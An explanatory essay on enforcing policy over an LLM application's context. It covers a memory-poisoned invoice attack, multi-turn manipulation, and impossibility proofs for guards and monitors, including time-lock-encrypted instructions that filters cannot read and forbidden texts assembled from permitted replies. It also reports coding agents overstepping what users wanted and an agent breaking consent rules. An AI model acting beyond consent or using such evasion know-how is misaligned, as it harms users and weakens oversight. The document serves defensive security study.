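# Why enforcing policy over conversational context is the hardest layer of LLM application security

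## What the context of an LLM application is, and where rules can be enforced

An LLM application is software that relies on a large language model (LLM), a program that reads text and writes text in reply. Examples include customer-service chatbots, coding assistants, and personal agents that read their owner's email and pay bills. The people who run an application usually have policies about what it may say, reveal or do, such as never giving out another customer's address or never paying an account the user has not approved. Enforcing these policies is part of the application's security, and engineers normally spread enforcement over several layers, each a different place in the software where a check can run.

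A filter can check some policies by reading a single message. For example, it can spot a credit card number in a reply without seeing the rest of the conversation. Other policies depend on what came before, such as whether the user gave permission ten messages ago or which document an account number came from. Checking those requires reading the context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output.

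### What goes into the context

A language model keeps nothing between calls. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the application has to send the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. The user sees one continuing conversation because the application resends the transcript each time, longer by one turn (a user message and the model's reply). Both companies can also store the history and assemble the transcript on their own servers, but the earlier text still goes into the model as input, and OpenAI still bills for it.

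Garby, Gordon and Sands formalize this in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026). They treat a conversation as a list of prompts and responses, $p_1, r_1, \ldots, p_n, r_n$. The model draws each new response $r_{i+1}$ from a probability distribution that depends on the whole conversation so far, joined end to end as $p_1 r_1 \cdots p_i r_i p_{i+1}$. This string is the model's only input, and labels inside it mark who supposedly wrote each part. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create a conversation*, the developer's instructions take precedence over the user's, and messages with the "assistant" label are "presumed to have been generated by the model". But according to Anthropic's guide, earlier replies need not have come from the model, since the application can write them itself. An old message in which the assistant confirms that it checked something is therefore weak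 evidence that the check happened, unless the application kept its own log.

Seven sorts of text commonly end up in the string, and different people can write to each.

| Part of the context | What it is | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Standing rules for the application | The developer, and the operator who deploys it |
| User turns | The user's messages | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes in |
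| Model replies | Earlier output | The model, and the application, which can insert replies |
| Memories | Text the application stores and puts into later sessions | The model or the application, drawing on anything in an earlier session |
| Retrieved documents | Text the application looks up and adds | Anyone who can edit the documents |
| Tool results | What email, search, databases and other programs return | The maker of the tool, and anyone whose content it fetches |
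| Compaction summaries | A summary that replaces a long history so that work can continue | A model, drawing on all of the above |

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, assigns the highest trust to the developer, high trust to the operator, medium trust to the user and the lowest trust to the environment, the source of web pages, documents and tool results. But Chu observes that most agents implicitly treat text from the environment as highly trustworthy. Memories and summaries make this ordering harder to maintain, because text from a stranger's email can come back later as a note in the application's own words.

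Aalto University's course text *Defending LLM Systems* recommends keeping text from different sources separate in the prompt and presenting retrieved text as reference material, never as instructions. It cautions that this separation will not by itself make the model behave as intended, but it gives the surrounding software something to build checks on.

Memory matters because it lasts beyond the session, which is one continuous conversation that ends when the application clears the context. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) reports that companies now routinely use agents with memory to manage calendars, process documents and send messages over many sessions.

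### Four places to check, and one invoice

A guardrail is a component outside the model that checks text or actions against a policy. Vendors divide the possible positions for guardrails differently. Microsoft's Foundry platform offers four: user input, tool call, tool response and output. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* has five categories, including one for retrieved documents. A newer Microsoft design, the Agent Control Specification, has eight, from agent start-up to shutdown. For the question of context, these positions can be grouped into four: a single request or other piece of incoming text, a single output, the accumulated context, and a tool action.

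A case from Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, illustrates how the four checks differ. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details for later. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and an instruction aimed at the model. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". Girrens and Wang use the case to motivate their design, which attaches labels to stored data. They did not run ordinary guardrails on it, so how the four checks would perform has to be inferred from the information available to each.

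A scanner for suspicious instructions might well catch the planted instruction on Monday, but the account number would remain. Girrens and Wang point out that this kind of attack needs no instruction. In such an attack, the agent carries out exactly the steps the user intended, but the money goes to the wrong account.

A check on a single request needs only the incoming text and a description of what to forbid, so it costs little to run, and it is enough for many policies. But in this example, both of the user's requests are ordinary office errands. A guardrail that scans the invoice on arrival would see a normal invoice, with nothing to show that Acme banks elsewhere. Guardrails in real software often check only one message at a time. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a setting that evaluates only the latest user message, which its documentation recommends for saving money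 in long conversations. Other guardrails do this by accident. A bug report for the web publishing system Drupal, *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, describes two guardrails that received the entire chat history but inspected only the final entry.

A checker at the output needs the reply and the facts that determine whether it is a breach, such as whose data it contains and who will read it. In Monday's reply the agent says it has saved the invoice details, and in Tuesday's it says it has paid the invoice. Neither reply reveals anything the user should not see, and the
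payment has already been made by the time the checker sees Tuesday's reply.

A check on the accumulated context can miss the fraud because the evidence is split between sessions. The checker needs every piece of text, in order, with its author and standing. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has a check on the full context just before each call to the model, and AWS's *Concepts* page for its guardrail service describes checking a whole exchange, with each message labelled by role. But on Monday the context holds a bad invoice and no payment. On Tuesday it holds a request for payment and a stored account number, and the invoice itself may be gone. Chu describes this as the general pattern of attacks across sessions. The planting looks like a normal write to memory, the use looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. A monitor, which is a guardrail that follows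 the trace (the ordered record of all messages and tool calls in a session) and can stop the session midway, has the same problem if its trace ends when the session does.

Even a checker with access to both days' context would need more than the usual labels. The label "tool result" identifies the channel the invoice came through but doesn't establish that Acme sent it.

The remaining place to enforce a rule is the tool action, just before the payment goes out. The checker needs the tool's name, its arguments, what the user authorised, and the provenance of each argument, meaning a record of where it came from. Without provenance, the payment passes because the agent is allowed to use the payment tool, the user asked for a payment, and the account number is well formed. *ActGov* (2026), which describes another system for checking tool calls, notes that a parameter may be harmless when the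 user supplied it and malicious when it came from an untrusted email. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) make the same point about outgoing email. A message is safe to send if its text depends only on a public document and unsafe if it depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file, even though the call to the email tool can look identical in both cases.

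Anthropic deliberately gives up provenance in a large deployed system. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the actions of the company's coding agent in place of a human approver. The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results so that planted text cannot reach the classifier, and removes the agent's own prose so that it cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. Anthropic accepts that, if the user never mentioned a particular job number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Auto mode is now the default on Claude Code's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

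A payment classifier built the same way could refuse any account number the user had not typed. It would then block every legitimate invoice along with the altered one, because the inputs it receives are the same for both.

Provenance that persists from Monday to Tuesday would separate them. So would a lookup against the list of suppliers' accounts that the finance department maintains, which doesn't require reading the conversation. Microsoft's specification leaves either job to the application's developer. Each check is independent of the others, so the application has to pass in a snapshot containing everything the policy needs to know about the session, including earlier tool calls and approvals.

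### Hostile users and hostile content

In the invoice case, the user is honest and the problem comes from a third party, a situation that much of the literature addresses. Prompt injection is text supplied as data that the model follows as an instruction. Researchers call it indirect when the text is in an email or web page that the agent reads on the user's behalf. Context poisoning is a broader term for planting false or hostile content in the history, memory or documents that a model will later rely on. The altered account number is an example, even though it contains no instruction.

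In other applications the user is the adversary. In multi-turn manipulation, the user steers a model towards a breach over several messages, none of which needs to look like a breach. Provenance is little help because every message does come from the user and is labelled correctly. The direction of the messages matters instead. Conversely, a monitor that looks for a user with bad intentions will find nothing on either Monday or Tuesday.

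Microsoft's Foundry lists "user prompt attacks" and "indirect attacks" as separate risks, and most proposed defences address one or the other. Girrens and Wang treat the user's query as trusted and put direct attacks from the user out of scope. Anthropic's classifier uses the user's messages to determine what is allowed, which makes sense for a programmer working on their own code but much less for a bank's public chatbot. Anyone who claims that a system secures the context therefore needs to specify whom it secures the context against.

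Breaches also happen without an attacker. Anthropic tested its classifier on a small sample of 52 real cases in which the coding agent had overstepped what its user wanted, and the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. For example, a user who had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

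### What "hardest" could mean

Difficulty comes in several forms, and a layer can be bad on one count and tolerable on another. Five questions separate them:

- Can anyone define the rule precisely enough for software to apply it?
- Can a checker detect breaches without flagging so much harmless activity that people switch it off?
- What does the checking cost in money and delay?
- How long does an error last? A bad reply may do its damage once, while a false memory can affect every session that draws on it.
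- Is there a dependable substitute, some other control that prevents the same harm without anyone having to judge the conversation?

The invoice case scores well on some criteria and poorly on others. The rule is easy to state, detection from the text alone is nearly impossible, the error lasts at least overnight, and the supplier list is a good substitute. Multi-turn manipulation of a chatbot that only produces text would score quite differently, partly because the rule is harder to state.

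No published study ranks the four places by difficulty. The closest comparison is by Leong, who tested six defences at four positions in an agent against one class of memory poisoning, in 5,040 runs on nine open models. Filters on the user's input never received the planted text, because it arrived through retrieval, the step that looks up documents and adds them to the context. Small classifiers at retrieval received the text but did not flag it, though larger models given the same document did. The only defence that worked for most models removed the agent's tool for recalling memories. This is good evidence that a check's position limits what it can catch, but the study covers one kind of attack and no hostile users, so it does not show which position is hardest.

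Chu classifies 116 papers by the component they concern and by how long an attack takes to unfold. Chu finds little research on attacks that span sessions, and no benchmark for them in the literature up to April 2026. The classification shows what researchers have studied, which may or may not reflect how difficult each problem is.

Another hope is that several imperfect checks add up to a good one. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 560 agent actions that should be blocked. A set of fixed rules and an LLM judge together missed 1.3% of them, about what one would expect if their errors were unrelated. Two LLM judges that each missed 10.5% alone would have missed 1.1% together if their errors were unrelated, but they missed 5.2%. All of Yang's checks read only the text of the proposed action, so it is still unknown whether a check on the context and a check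 on the action tend to miss the same cases.

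## Proofs about what a filter or monitor can decide

Yang's figures measure how often particular checks failed on particular actions. Other researchers have studied which rules even the best-built check could enforce without errors. Several of their results are impossibility proofs. Each proof rests on assumptions about the rule, the model or the check, and many real guardrails don't meet those assumptions, so the proofs don't show that guardrails are futile.

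### Rules that a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

The oldest of these results comes from *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), which studied mechanisms that follow a program one step at a time and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls, most operating system access controls, and monitors on an agent's tool calls work this way. Such a mechanism has a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

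Schneider derives three conditions that a rule must meet before such a mechanism can enforce it:

- Each run complies or fails on its own, without comparison to other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- A run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps, so there is a definite point at which to stop it.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. Informally, a safety property says that some specified bad thing never happens.

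One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The rule depends on history, since the same send is allowed before the read and forbidden after it. But the monitor only has to store whether the program has read a file, so enforcing the rule takes almost no memory or computation.

Other reasonable rules fail the conditions. A guarantee that a customer who pays will eventually get the service has no definite point of breach, because the seller might still deliver tomorrow. Rules about information flow fail because a single run is not enough to determine whether a reply leaks a secret. That depends on whether the reply would have been different had the secret been different. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking every message once the program has touched the secret, but this also blocks harmless messages.

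Meeting the three conditions is not enough. The monitor has to receive every relevant step, be able to stop the program, and be out of the program's reach. Someone also has to list every way the program could do what the policy forbids. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

Ray (2026) applies this analysis to agents that call tools in *What Can Be Enforced?*. The running example is an assistant with access to email and payments, under three rules. It must never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list, never transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day, and send nothing after the user revokes its access. The payment cap and the revocation rule both depend on history, and a gate in front of the tools can enforce both exactly by keeping a running total for each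 recipient and recording whether the user has revoked access. The email rule concerns only one message at a time, but enforcing it requires judging whether the message contains personal information, and that judgement is fallible.

Ray proves that a gate can enforce exactly those safety properties whose permitted histories it can recognise with its memory, provided it gets correct answers to any questions about meaning that the rule raises. In the example, the difficulty comes from the meaning of the text, not the length of the history.

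Rules about actions also allow proofs about the policy itself. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine for agents that can search for a sequence of permitted actions leading to a state the policy's author wants to rule out. The engine aims either to prove that no such sequence exists or to find one within a search budget. Such a proof covers only the states the author thought to forbid. The policy in the experiments has 24 rules plus numerous allowlists and exemptions, and *Tether* describes writing such a policy as tedious and error-prone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that monitors of running agents offer guarantees for only one step or a short stretch of steps, and finds no system that reliably ensures, at scale, that a task made up of safe actions is itself safe.

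### Judging text and judging actions

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out when a check on text can be perfect. They treat a language model as a program that turns a prompt and some random choices into an output, which is a finite string of symbols. A policy is a set $B$ of forbidden strings. A guard is a program that reads the prompt and the output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. They then define three properties:

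- A guard is **sound** if it blocks every forbidden output.
- A guard is **permissive** if it passes every permitted output.
- A guard is **exact** if it is both sound and permissive.

A guard that blocks everything is sound, and a guard that passes everything is permissive, so each property is easy to get alone.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a model that can produce any finite string, given the right prompt and random choices. For such a model, an exact guard exists if and only if $B$ is decidable, meaning that some program can correctly determine, for every string, whether it belongs to $B$ in finite time. If $B$ is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. Every sound guard then blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and every permissive guard passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

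If a program decides $B$, that program can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists, and let $w$ be any string. Some prompt leads the model to produce $w$, and a computer can find one by trying every combination of prompt and random choices in a fixed order until $w$ appears. Given that prompt and $w$, the guard blocks $w$ if and only if $w$ is in $B$. The search and the guard together therefore decide $B$, so if no program can decide $B$, no exact guard exists.

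The claim about infinitely many errors follows from the same construction. If this procedure were wrong on only finitely many strings, adding a list of corrections would make it decide $B$, which is impossible.

An exact guard is almost by definition a decision procedure, so the theorem depends mostly on finding policies that are undecidable. For this, Amer and colleagues draw on classical results, including Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running.

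| Rule | Exact enforcement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never output a phrase from a fixed list | Possible | A text search finds every case |
| Never output a false statement of arithmetic | Impossible | No program can sort all true statements of arithmetic from all false ones |
| Never output a program that would perform a harmful action when run | Impossible | Predicting this for every program would solve Turing's problem |
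| Never output a message that would lead a perfectly obedient reader, with unlimited time and memory, to a harmful action | Impossible | The message could contain any program |
| Never perform an action on a fixed list | Possible | A monitor can recognise each action as it comes up and stop it |

The impossible cases assume a model that can produce all the strings involved. The obedient reader is an idealisation, and Amer and colleagues say their result about it is not a theorem about persuasion. An agent that reads documents does not fit the definition either.

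The last row of the table comes from Theorem 2, which replaces outputs with sequences of actions. An exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences is decidable. This favours checking actions. For example, suppose a program performs a long calculation and deletes the user's files if the calculation ever finishes. A guard that reads the program's text has to work out in advance whether the calculation will finish, and no method can do that for every calculation. A monitor doesn't have to predict this, because it can wait and block the deletion if the program attempts it.

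A monitor has this advantage only if it can recognise the harm in the action itself. Many harmful programs perform ordinary operations such as writing a file, and the harm is in the file's contents. A monitor that must decide whether a string is safe before delivering it faces the same problem as a guard, and Amer and colleagues prove that it does no better. In the invoice fraud, the payment is also an ordinary operation, but the rule becomes decidable once the monitor can look up the supplier's real account.

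### Perfect enforcement and measured error

Theorem 1 counts strings, so it does not predict how often a guardrail will fail. The strings that a guard gets wrong might almost never be produced. Amer and colleagues prove that low average error is always possible in principle. For any probability distribution over outputs and any error rate above zero, say 0.1%, some finite set of strings accounts for more than 99.9% of the probability. A guard that stores the right answer for each of those strings and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden output, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. But someone has to know the right answers, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can supply them for every such set.

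A detector that scores 99% on a benchmark therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, and the theorem is no reason to expect a low score.

A guard's average error rate is less informative when someone is searching for inputs it gets wrong. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound of $\alpha\sigma\lambda$ on the expected loss per use, where $\alpha$ is the chance that the user is an adversary, $\sigma$ is the chance that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the guard, and $\lambda$ is the minimum damage from such an output. If one use in a thousand is hostile, one hostile use in ten succeeds, and each success costs at least $10,000, the expected loss is at least $1 per use. The bound holds however low the error rate is among ordinary users, and even when the policy is decidable.

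Theorem 1 does not apply to a model whose outputs have a maximum length. Deployed models have such a limit, so their possible outputs are finite in number, and an exact guard exists as a table of the right answer for each one. The table would be enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows $10^{5000}$ possible replies of 1,000 tokens. For an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the correct table for every length limit. Amer and colleagues add that this does not make the guard for any particular system unavailable or computationally demanding. The theorem therefore does not settle the matter for a real model, where the question is how much computation and information a good check needs.

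Ray shows that when a fallible checker is limited in what it can read and how many breaches it may miss, it has a minimum rate of false alarms. No ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information can get below that minimum. Giving the checker more information can lower the minimum and never raises it, so the best possible checker that reads the whole conversation is at least as good as the best possible checker that reads only the latest message. Actual classifiers may still do worse with more text, because nothing guarantees that they use it well. The result also assumes that blocking an action does not change what comes next, which is false when an attacker learns from refusals.

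### Filters that run faster than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study how much computation a filter needs. Their main theorem is that, for some untrusted models, no filter that reads prompts before they reach the model can work if it runs much faster than the model.

The argument relies on time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that decrypting it takes a set amount of computation that can't be sped up by adding computers in parallel. A prompt can carry an instruction encrypted this way, and any program that runs too briefly to decrypt it can't distinguish that prompt from an ordinary one. The model has enough time to decrypt the instruction and follow it, but the filter does not.

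The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers have good reason to believe but have not proved. It also requires a model designed to look for sealed instructions and follow them, behaviour that Ball and colleagues call contrived. Three other theorems cover filters that can use more computing time than the model, but in two of them the model cooperates with the attacker through a cryptographic key. In the third, which concerns output filters, Ball and colleagues construct both the model and the measure of which outputs are harmful.

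Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This is correct as a claim about guarantees for any model, but it is not a prediction about a particular model that a company trained in the usual way. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, and cite a 2016 attack that stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed a theoretical edge case. A more ordinary gap in ability already matters, since Leong's small classifiers missed what larger models caught.

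Ball and colleagues argue against making the filter as powerful as the model, because anyone who had a trustworthy filter that strong could use it in place of the model. This argument makes sense when the model itself is untrusted. In many applications, however, the operator trusts the model well enough and worries about users or documents, so a second copy of the same model is a reasonable filter. The main theorem doesn't rule this out, though the operator has to pay to run the second copy.

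### Wrappers that rewrite prompts

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for a narrower kind of defence, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. No such wrapper can be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), utility-preserving (safe prompts go through unchanged) and complete (the model's behaviour is safe for every prompt after rewriting) at the same time. The result holds when the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece, and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

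Suppose, as a one-dimensional example, that prompts lie along a line with risk scores from 0 to 1, and that scores below 0.5 count as safe. The wrapper must leave prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt is not safe. The general proof has the same structure, and Bhatt and colleagues checked it with the proof assistant Lean.

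Bhatt and colleagues also give a wrapper that escapes their theorems. It leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged and replaces every other prompt with a fixed safe one. This wrapper is complete and preserves utility, but it is discontinuous at 0.5. A guardrail that refuses some requests has the same kind of discontinuity. They state that their theorems do not cover blocklists, classifiers that reject inputs, output filters, human review, training or changes to the model. These include most of the guardrails in use.

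Text is not continuous, so the paper also gives a version for finite sets of prompts. In that version, a complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This loses information, but such a defence is supposed to replace many bad requests with one harmless request.

Even where the basic theorem applies, it guarantees only a small failure, at one prompt exactly on the threshold. If the model politely refuses that prompt, no harm follows. A larger unsafe region persists only if risk rises steeply near the threshold relative to how much the wrapper can reduce it. In earlier mapping experiments that Bhatt and colleagues discuss, GPT-5-Mini never exceeded the threshold of 0.5, so the theorems did not apply to it.

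### Instructions and data inside the model

Another approach is to rely on the model to keep instructions separate from data. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that the usual architecture cannot guarantee this. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a given token gets the same numbers whether it came from the developer or from a stranger's email. Later layers combine these numbers with information from the surrounding text, and the results are called representations.

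Suppose a classifier examines one representation and has to say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve is

$$\text{error} = \frac{1 - \mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the trusted and untrusted distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. With $\mathrm{TV} = 0.9$, the error is $(1 - 0.9)/2 = 0.05$, so the best possible classifier still mislabels 5% of cases. Only $\mathrm{TV} = 1$ gives an error of zero.

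The formula is standard statistics, but the claim that TV is below 1 needs support. Pant and colleagues can prove it for single tokens before any blending, because instructions and ordinary messages share words. Between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in their collection of system prompts, depending on the model family, also appeared in a sample of user messages. However, a sensible defence would use the later representations, which carry information about context and position, and the paper only assumes that those overlap.

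Their evidence for the assumption comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They measured the distance between representations of instructions and of user text at five depths. It rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 a quarter of the way through, then fell to 0.76 near the output. These numbers use a different measure of distance, so they cannot go into the formula. Also, 300 samples of each kind cannot establish that two distributions overlap in a space with thousands of dimensions. The overlap may well be real, but its size matters, because the best classifier would make only one mistake in a million if TV were 0.999998.

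The main theorem adds the premises that untrusted text feeds into the computation that determines refusals and tool calls, and that training covers a finite number of the endless ways to express the same content. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the shared computation can guarantee that these decisions depend only on what the untrusted text means. The last step of the proof moves from "cannot guarantee" to "fails", which doesn't follow. Finite training does not guarantee how any learned system will behave on new inputs, but this doesn't show that a given model will fail. When Pant and colleagues tried five types of attack on two small models, both models refused every time. The attacks changed the length and wording of some replies, which Pant and colleagues acknowledge is not a breach under their own definition.

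They list several designs that escape the theorem:

- separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, with a restricted connection between them
- attention (the mechanism that blends information between tokens) with fixed limits on what untrusted text can influence
- provenance tags that users cannot write and that persist through every layer
- a policy engine outside the model that makes the decisions about tool calls

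An application developer who rents a model from a vendor can usually adopt only the external policy engine. Systems based on information-flow control, which label data and use the labels to decide which actions to block, are of this type. A design to which the theorem does not apply can still be insecure. A model may ignore a tag that marks where text came from, and even perfect separation of instructions from data would not have stopped the invoice fraud, because a false account number is data.

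### What a conversation adds

Most of these proofs apply to any string of text, whether it is a single message or a whole context. One short message can contain a program whose behaviour no guard can predict. The sealed instructions in Ball and colleagues' proof fit in one prompt. Pant and colleagues' proof requires trusted and untrusted text in the same input, which a single request with a pasted web page provides. Bhatt and colleagues prove a theorem about conversations of many turns by applying the one-turn result separately at each turn. The history may affect how risky a prompt is, but the proof doesn't use it.

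In Amer and colleagues' model, whether an output is forbidden does not depend on the prompt, though in real policies it often does. "Your balance is $400" is a fine reply to the account holder but a breach if anyone else is asking. One could easily redefine a policy as a set of forbidden pairs of context and reply, and much the same argument would work. Decidability would still be the dividing line, however long the context was.

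Schneider's file-reading rule and Ray's payment cap suggest that tracking history is often the easy part of enforcement, as long as the monitor can recognise the relevant events. None of these proofs shows that accumulated context is harder to police than a single request.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that bears more directly on context. Its example is an assistant that schedules meetings and may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In two runs, the user has the same free slots, but the assistant offers 10 o'clock when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and 3 o'clock when that slot is a confidential interview. Either offer is acceptable on its own, but if the reason for the busy slot caused the difference, the assistant has used information for a purpose the user did not authorise.

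The rule requires any two runs to disclose the same things when they differ only in information the assistant may not use. A single run always complies, because it agrees with itself. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can therefore never flag a violation, even if it reads the whole context. This applies Schneider's point about information flow to agents. The alternatives are to compare runs or to accept false alarms, for instance by blocking all disclosures once the assistant has read the private details. Comparing runs gives only statistical evidence, because a language model's replies vary randomly.

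Pandey and colleagues surveyed six guardrails and found none that compares runs. They also gave nine language models a constructed example of a violation that can only be detected by comparing two runs. The models approved almost everything when they judged one action at a time, but they flagged the violation when they could read both runs together.

The same work shows that a monitor with the right records can check other rules within a single run, including consent, delegated authority and whether an action fits the user's task. In one experiment, a live agent broke a rule about combined consent in 22 of 60 runs, and a guard that tracked consent across actions eliminated the violations. The impossibility result also applies to checks on the output or the tool call if they examine one run at a time, so it does not show that the context is uniquely weak.

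Schneider assumed that the monitored program could not tamper with what the monitor receives, but in an LLM application, part of the trace is text that strangers wrote. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), policies that use the relationships between events or their timing can be more discriminating, but they depend on trace content that an attacker can write into. A rule that looks for the user's approval somewhere in the conversation may have this weakness, while a rule that counts payments in the bank's own log does not.

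A user can also collect answers over a conversation. Amer and colleagues classify each output separately and do not analyze attacks that combine several permitted outputs.

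## Proofs about permitted answers that add up to a forbidden one

Database designers faced this problem decades before language models. A statistical database answers questions about groups of people while keeping each person's record secret. InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* describes the security problem as inference, because a user may be able to work out an individual's data from one query or a series of them.

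Suppose a department has five employees, and its payroll database reports only average salaries for groups of four or more. One query shows that the five earn an average of 50,000, or 250,000 in total. Another shows that everyone except the newest employee earns an average of 48,000, or 192,000 in total. The newest employee therefore earns 58,000. The database allows both queries, and neither reveals that salary by itself.

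### Checking each query against earlier ones

One remedy is query auditing, which Adam and Wortmann (1989) listed in their survey as a way to restrict queries. *A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy* (Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2008) informally describes auditing as examining past actions to check whether they conformed to official policies. An offline auditor looks for breaches in a finished list of queries and answers. An online auditor checks whether each new answer, combined with the earlier ones, would reveal something forbidden before it is released.

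It is fairly easy to check whether permitted answers about salaries add up to a forbidden one. Each answer is an equation, and ordinary algebra shows whether the equations together determine anyone's salary. The method assumes a salary could be any number, so it can miss breaches when only a few values are possible.

Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with yes/no data. Let $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$ each be 1 if a certain person has an illness and 0 if not, and suppose the database has answered three queries:

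$$x + y + w = 1, \qquad y + z = 1, \qquad x + z = 1$$

These equations would have many solutions if the variables could be any numbers, but here each must be 0 or 1. The last two equations imply that $x = y$. If both were 1, the first total would be at least 2, so both are 0. Therefore $w$ and $z$ are 1, and anyone given the three harmless-looking counts can work out all four diagnoses.

*Auditing Boolean Attributes* (Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan, 2000) proves results suggesting that no efficient method can audit such data in general. *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) classifies the problem exactly, as coNP-complete. Showing that a person's value is still secret takes only two sets of values that fit every answer and differ for that person. Showing that the value is no longer secret requires ruling out every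 alternative, and 50 people have $2^{50}$ possible combinations of values, about a quadrillion. Nobody knows a method that avoids such a search in the worst case, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

Some databases can be much easier to audit. Kleinberg and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for queries that cover a range in one dimension, such as everyone aged 40 to 50, but the problem is hard again in two dimensions. They also propose a cautious auditor that can safely answer as long as every person has a counterpart with the opposite value who appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping the two people's values would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers cannot reveal either value. However, this auditor also refuses some queries that would have been safe.

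Refusals can leak information too. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Kobbi Nissim, a user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. The auditor refuses. It needs to refuse only if the answer would reveal one of the numbers, which happens only when all three are 5, so the refusal reveals all of them. The solution is to base each refusal only on the queries and earlier answers, which the user already has. A chatbot that declines to comment only when the true answer is embarrassing has the same flaw.

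### The Chinese Wall rule

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalizes a simpler history-dependent rule that financial firms apply to their analysts. An analyst with inside information about one company must not advise its competitors. The firm's computer groups files by company and puts competing companies into the same conflict-of-interest class.

The files an analyst may read depend on which files that analyst has already read. Suppose the firm holds files on Oil Company A, Oil Company B and a bank. A new analyst may open any of them. After opening a file on Oil Company A, the analyst may still read about the bank but not about Oil Company B. Starting with Oil Company B would instead close the files on Oil Company A.

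The computer enforces the rule by keeping a table of who has opened which file. It grants a request if the analyst has already opened a file on the same company, or has opened nothing in that company's class. This takes one lookup, whereas auditing sums of yes/no data may take an enormous search. The rule needs little computation because someone decided in advance which combinations are dangerous, and it forbids them whether or not the particular files would reveal anything together.

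This restriction means the firm needs at least five analysts to cover a class of five companies. If the five analysts each cover a different car maker but all choose the same oil company, none of them can cover its competitor.

Brewer and Nash insist that the rule apply to the human user. If the computer kept a separate record for each program an analyst runs, the analyst could read two competitors' files by opening each in a different program. An LLM application that starts a new record with every session has the same weakness.

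Information can also travel through other people. If one analyst copies data about Oil Company A into the bank's file, a colleague who covers the bank and Oil Company B can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore restrict writing as well as reading. Kessler (1992) observes in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that this restriction lets a user write to only one object, and only early on, and proposes adding new walls as information moves. An assistant that shares memory between users would create the same indirect route.

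### Permitted outputs from a language model

A filter that checks a chatbot's replies one at a time has much the same weakness as the payroll rule. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that a complex forbidden text is made of permissible parts and a structure that joins them. A user who knows the structure can request the parts in separate conversations and put them together. The filter can ensure that each reply is permitted, but it has no access to the other replies or to the structure. The paper notes that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, where several robots together poison a person although each robot's action seems innocent.

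Taken literally, the argument is too broad, because it applies even to single letters, which make up every forbidden text and which no chatbot can avoid producing. But as Glukhov and colleagues point out, a user who can arrange the letters into the forbidden text must already know it. The danger depends on how much the answers add to what the user knew, which they say has to be assessed case by case.

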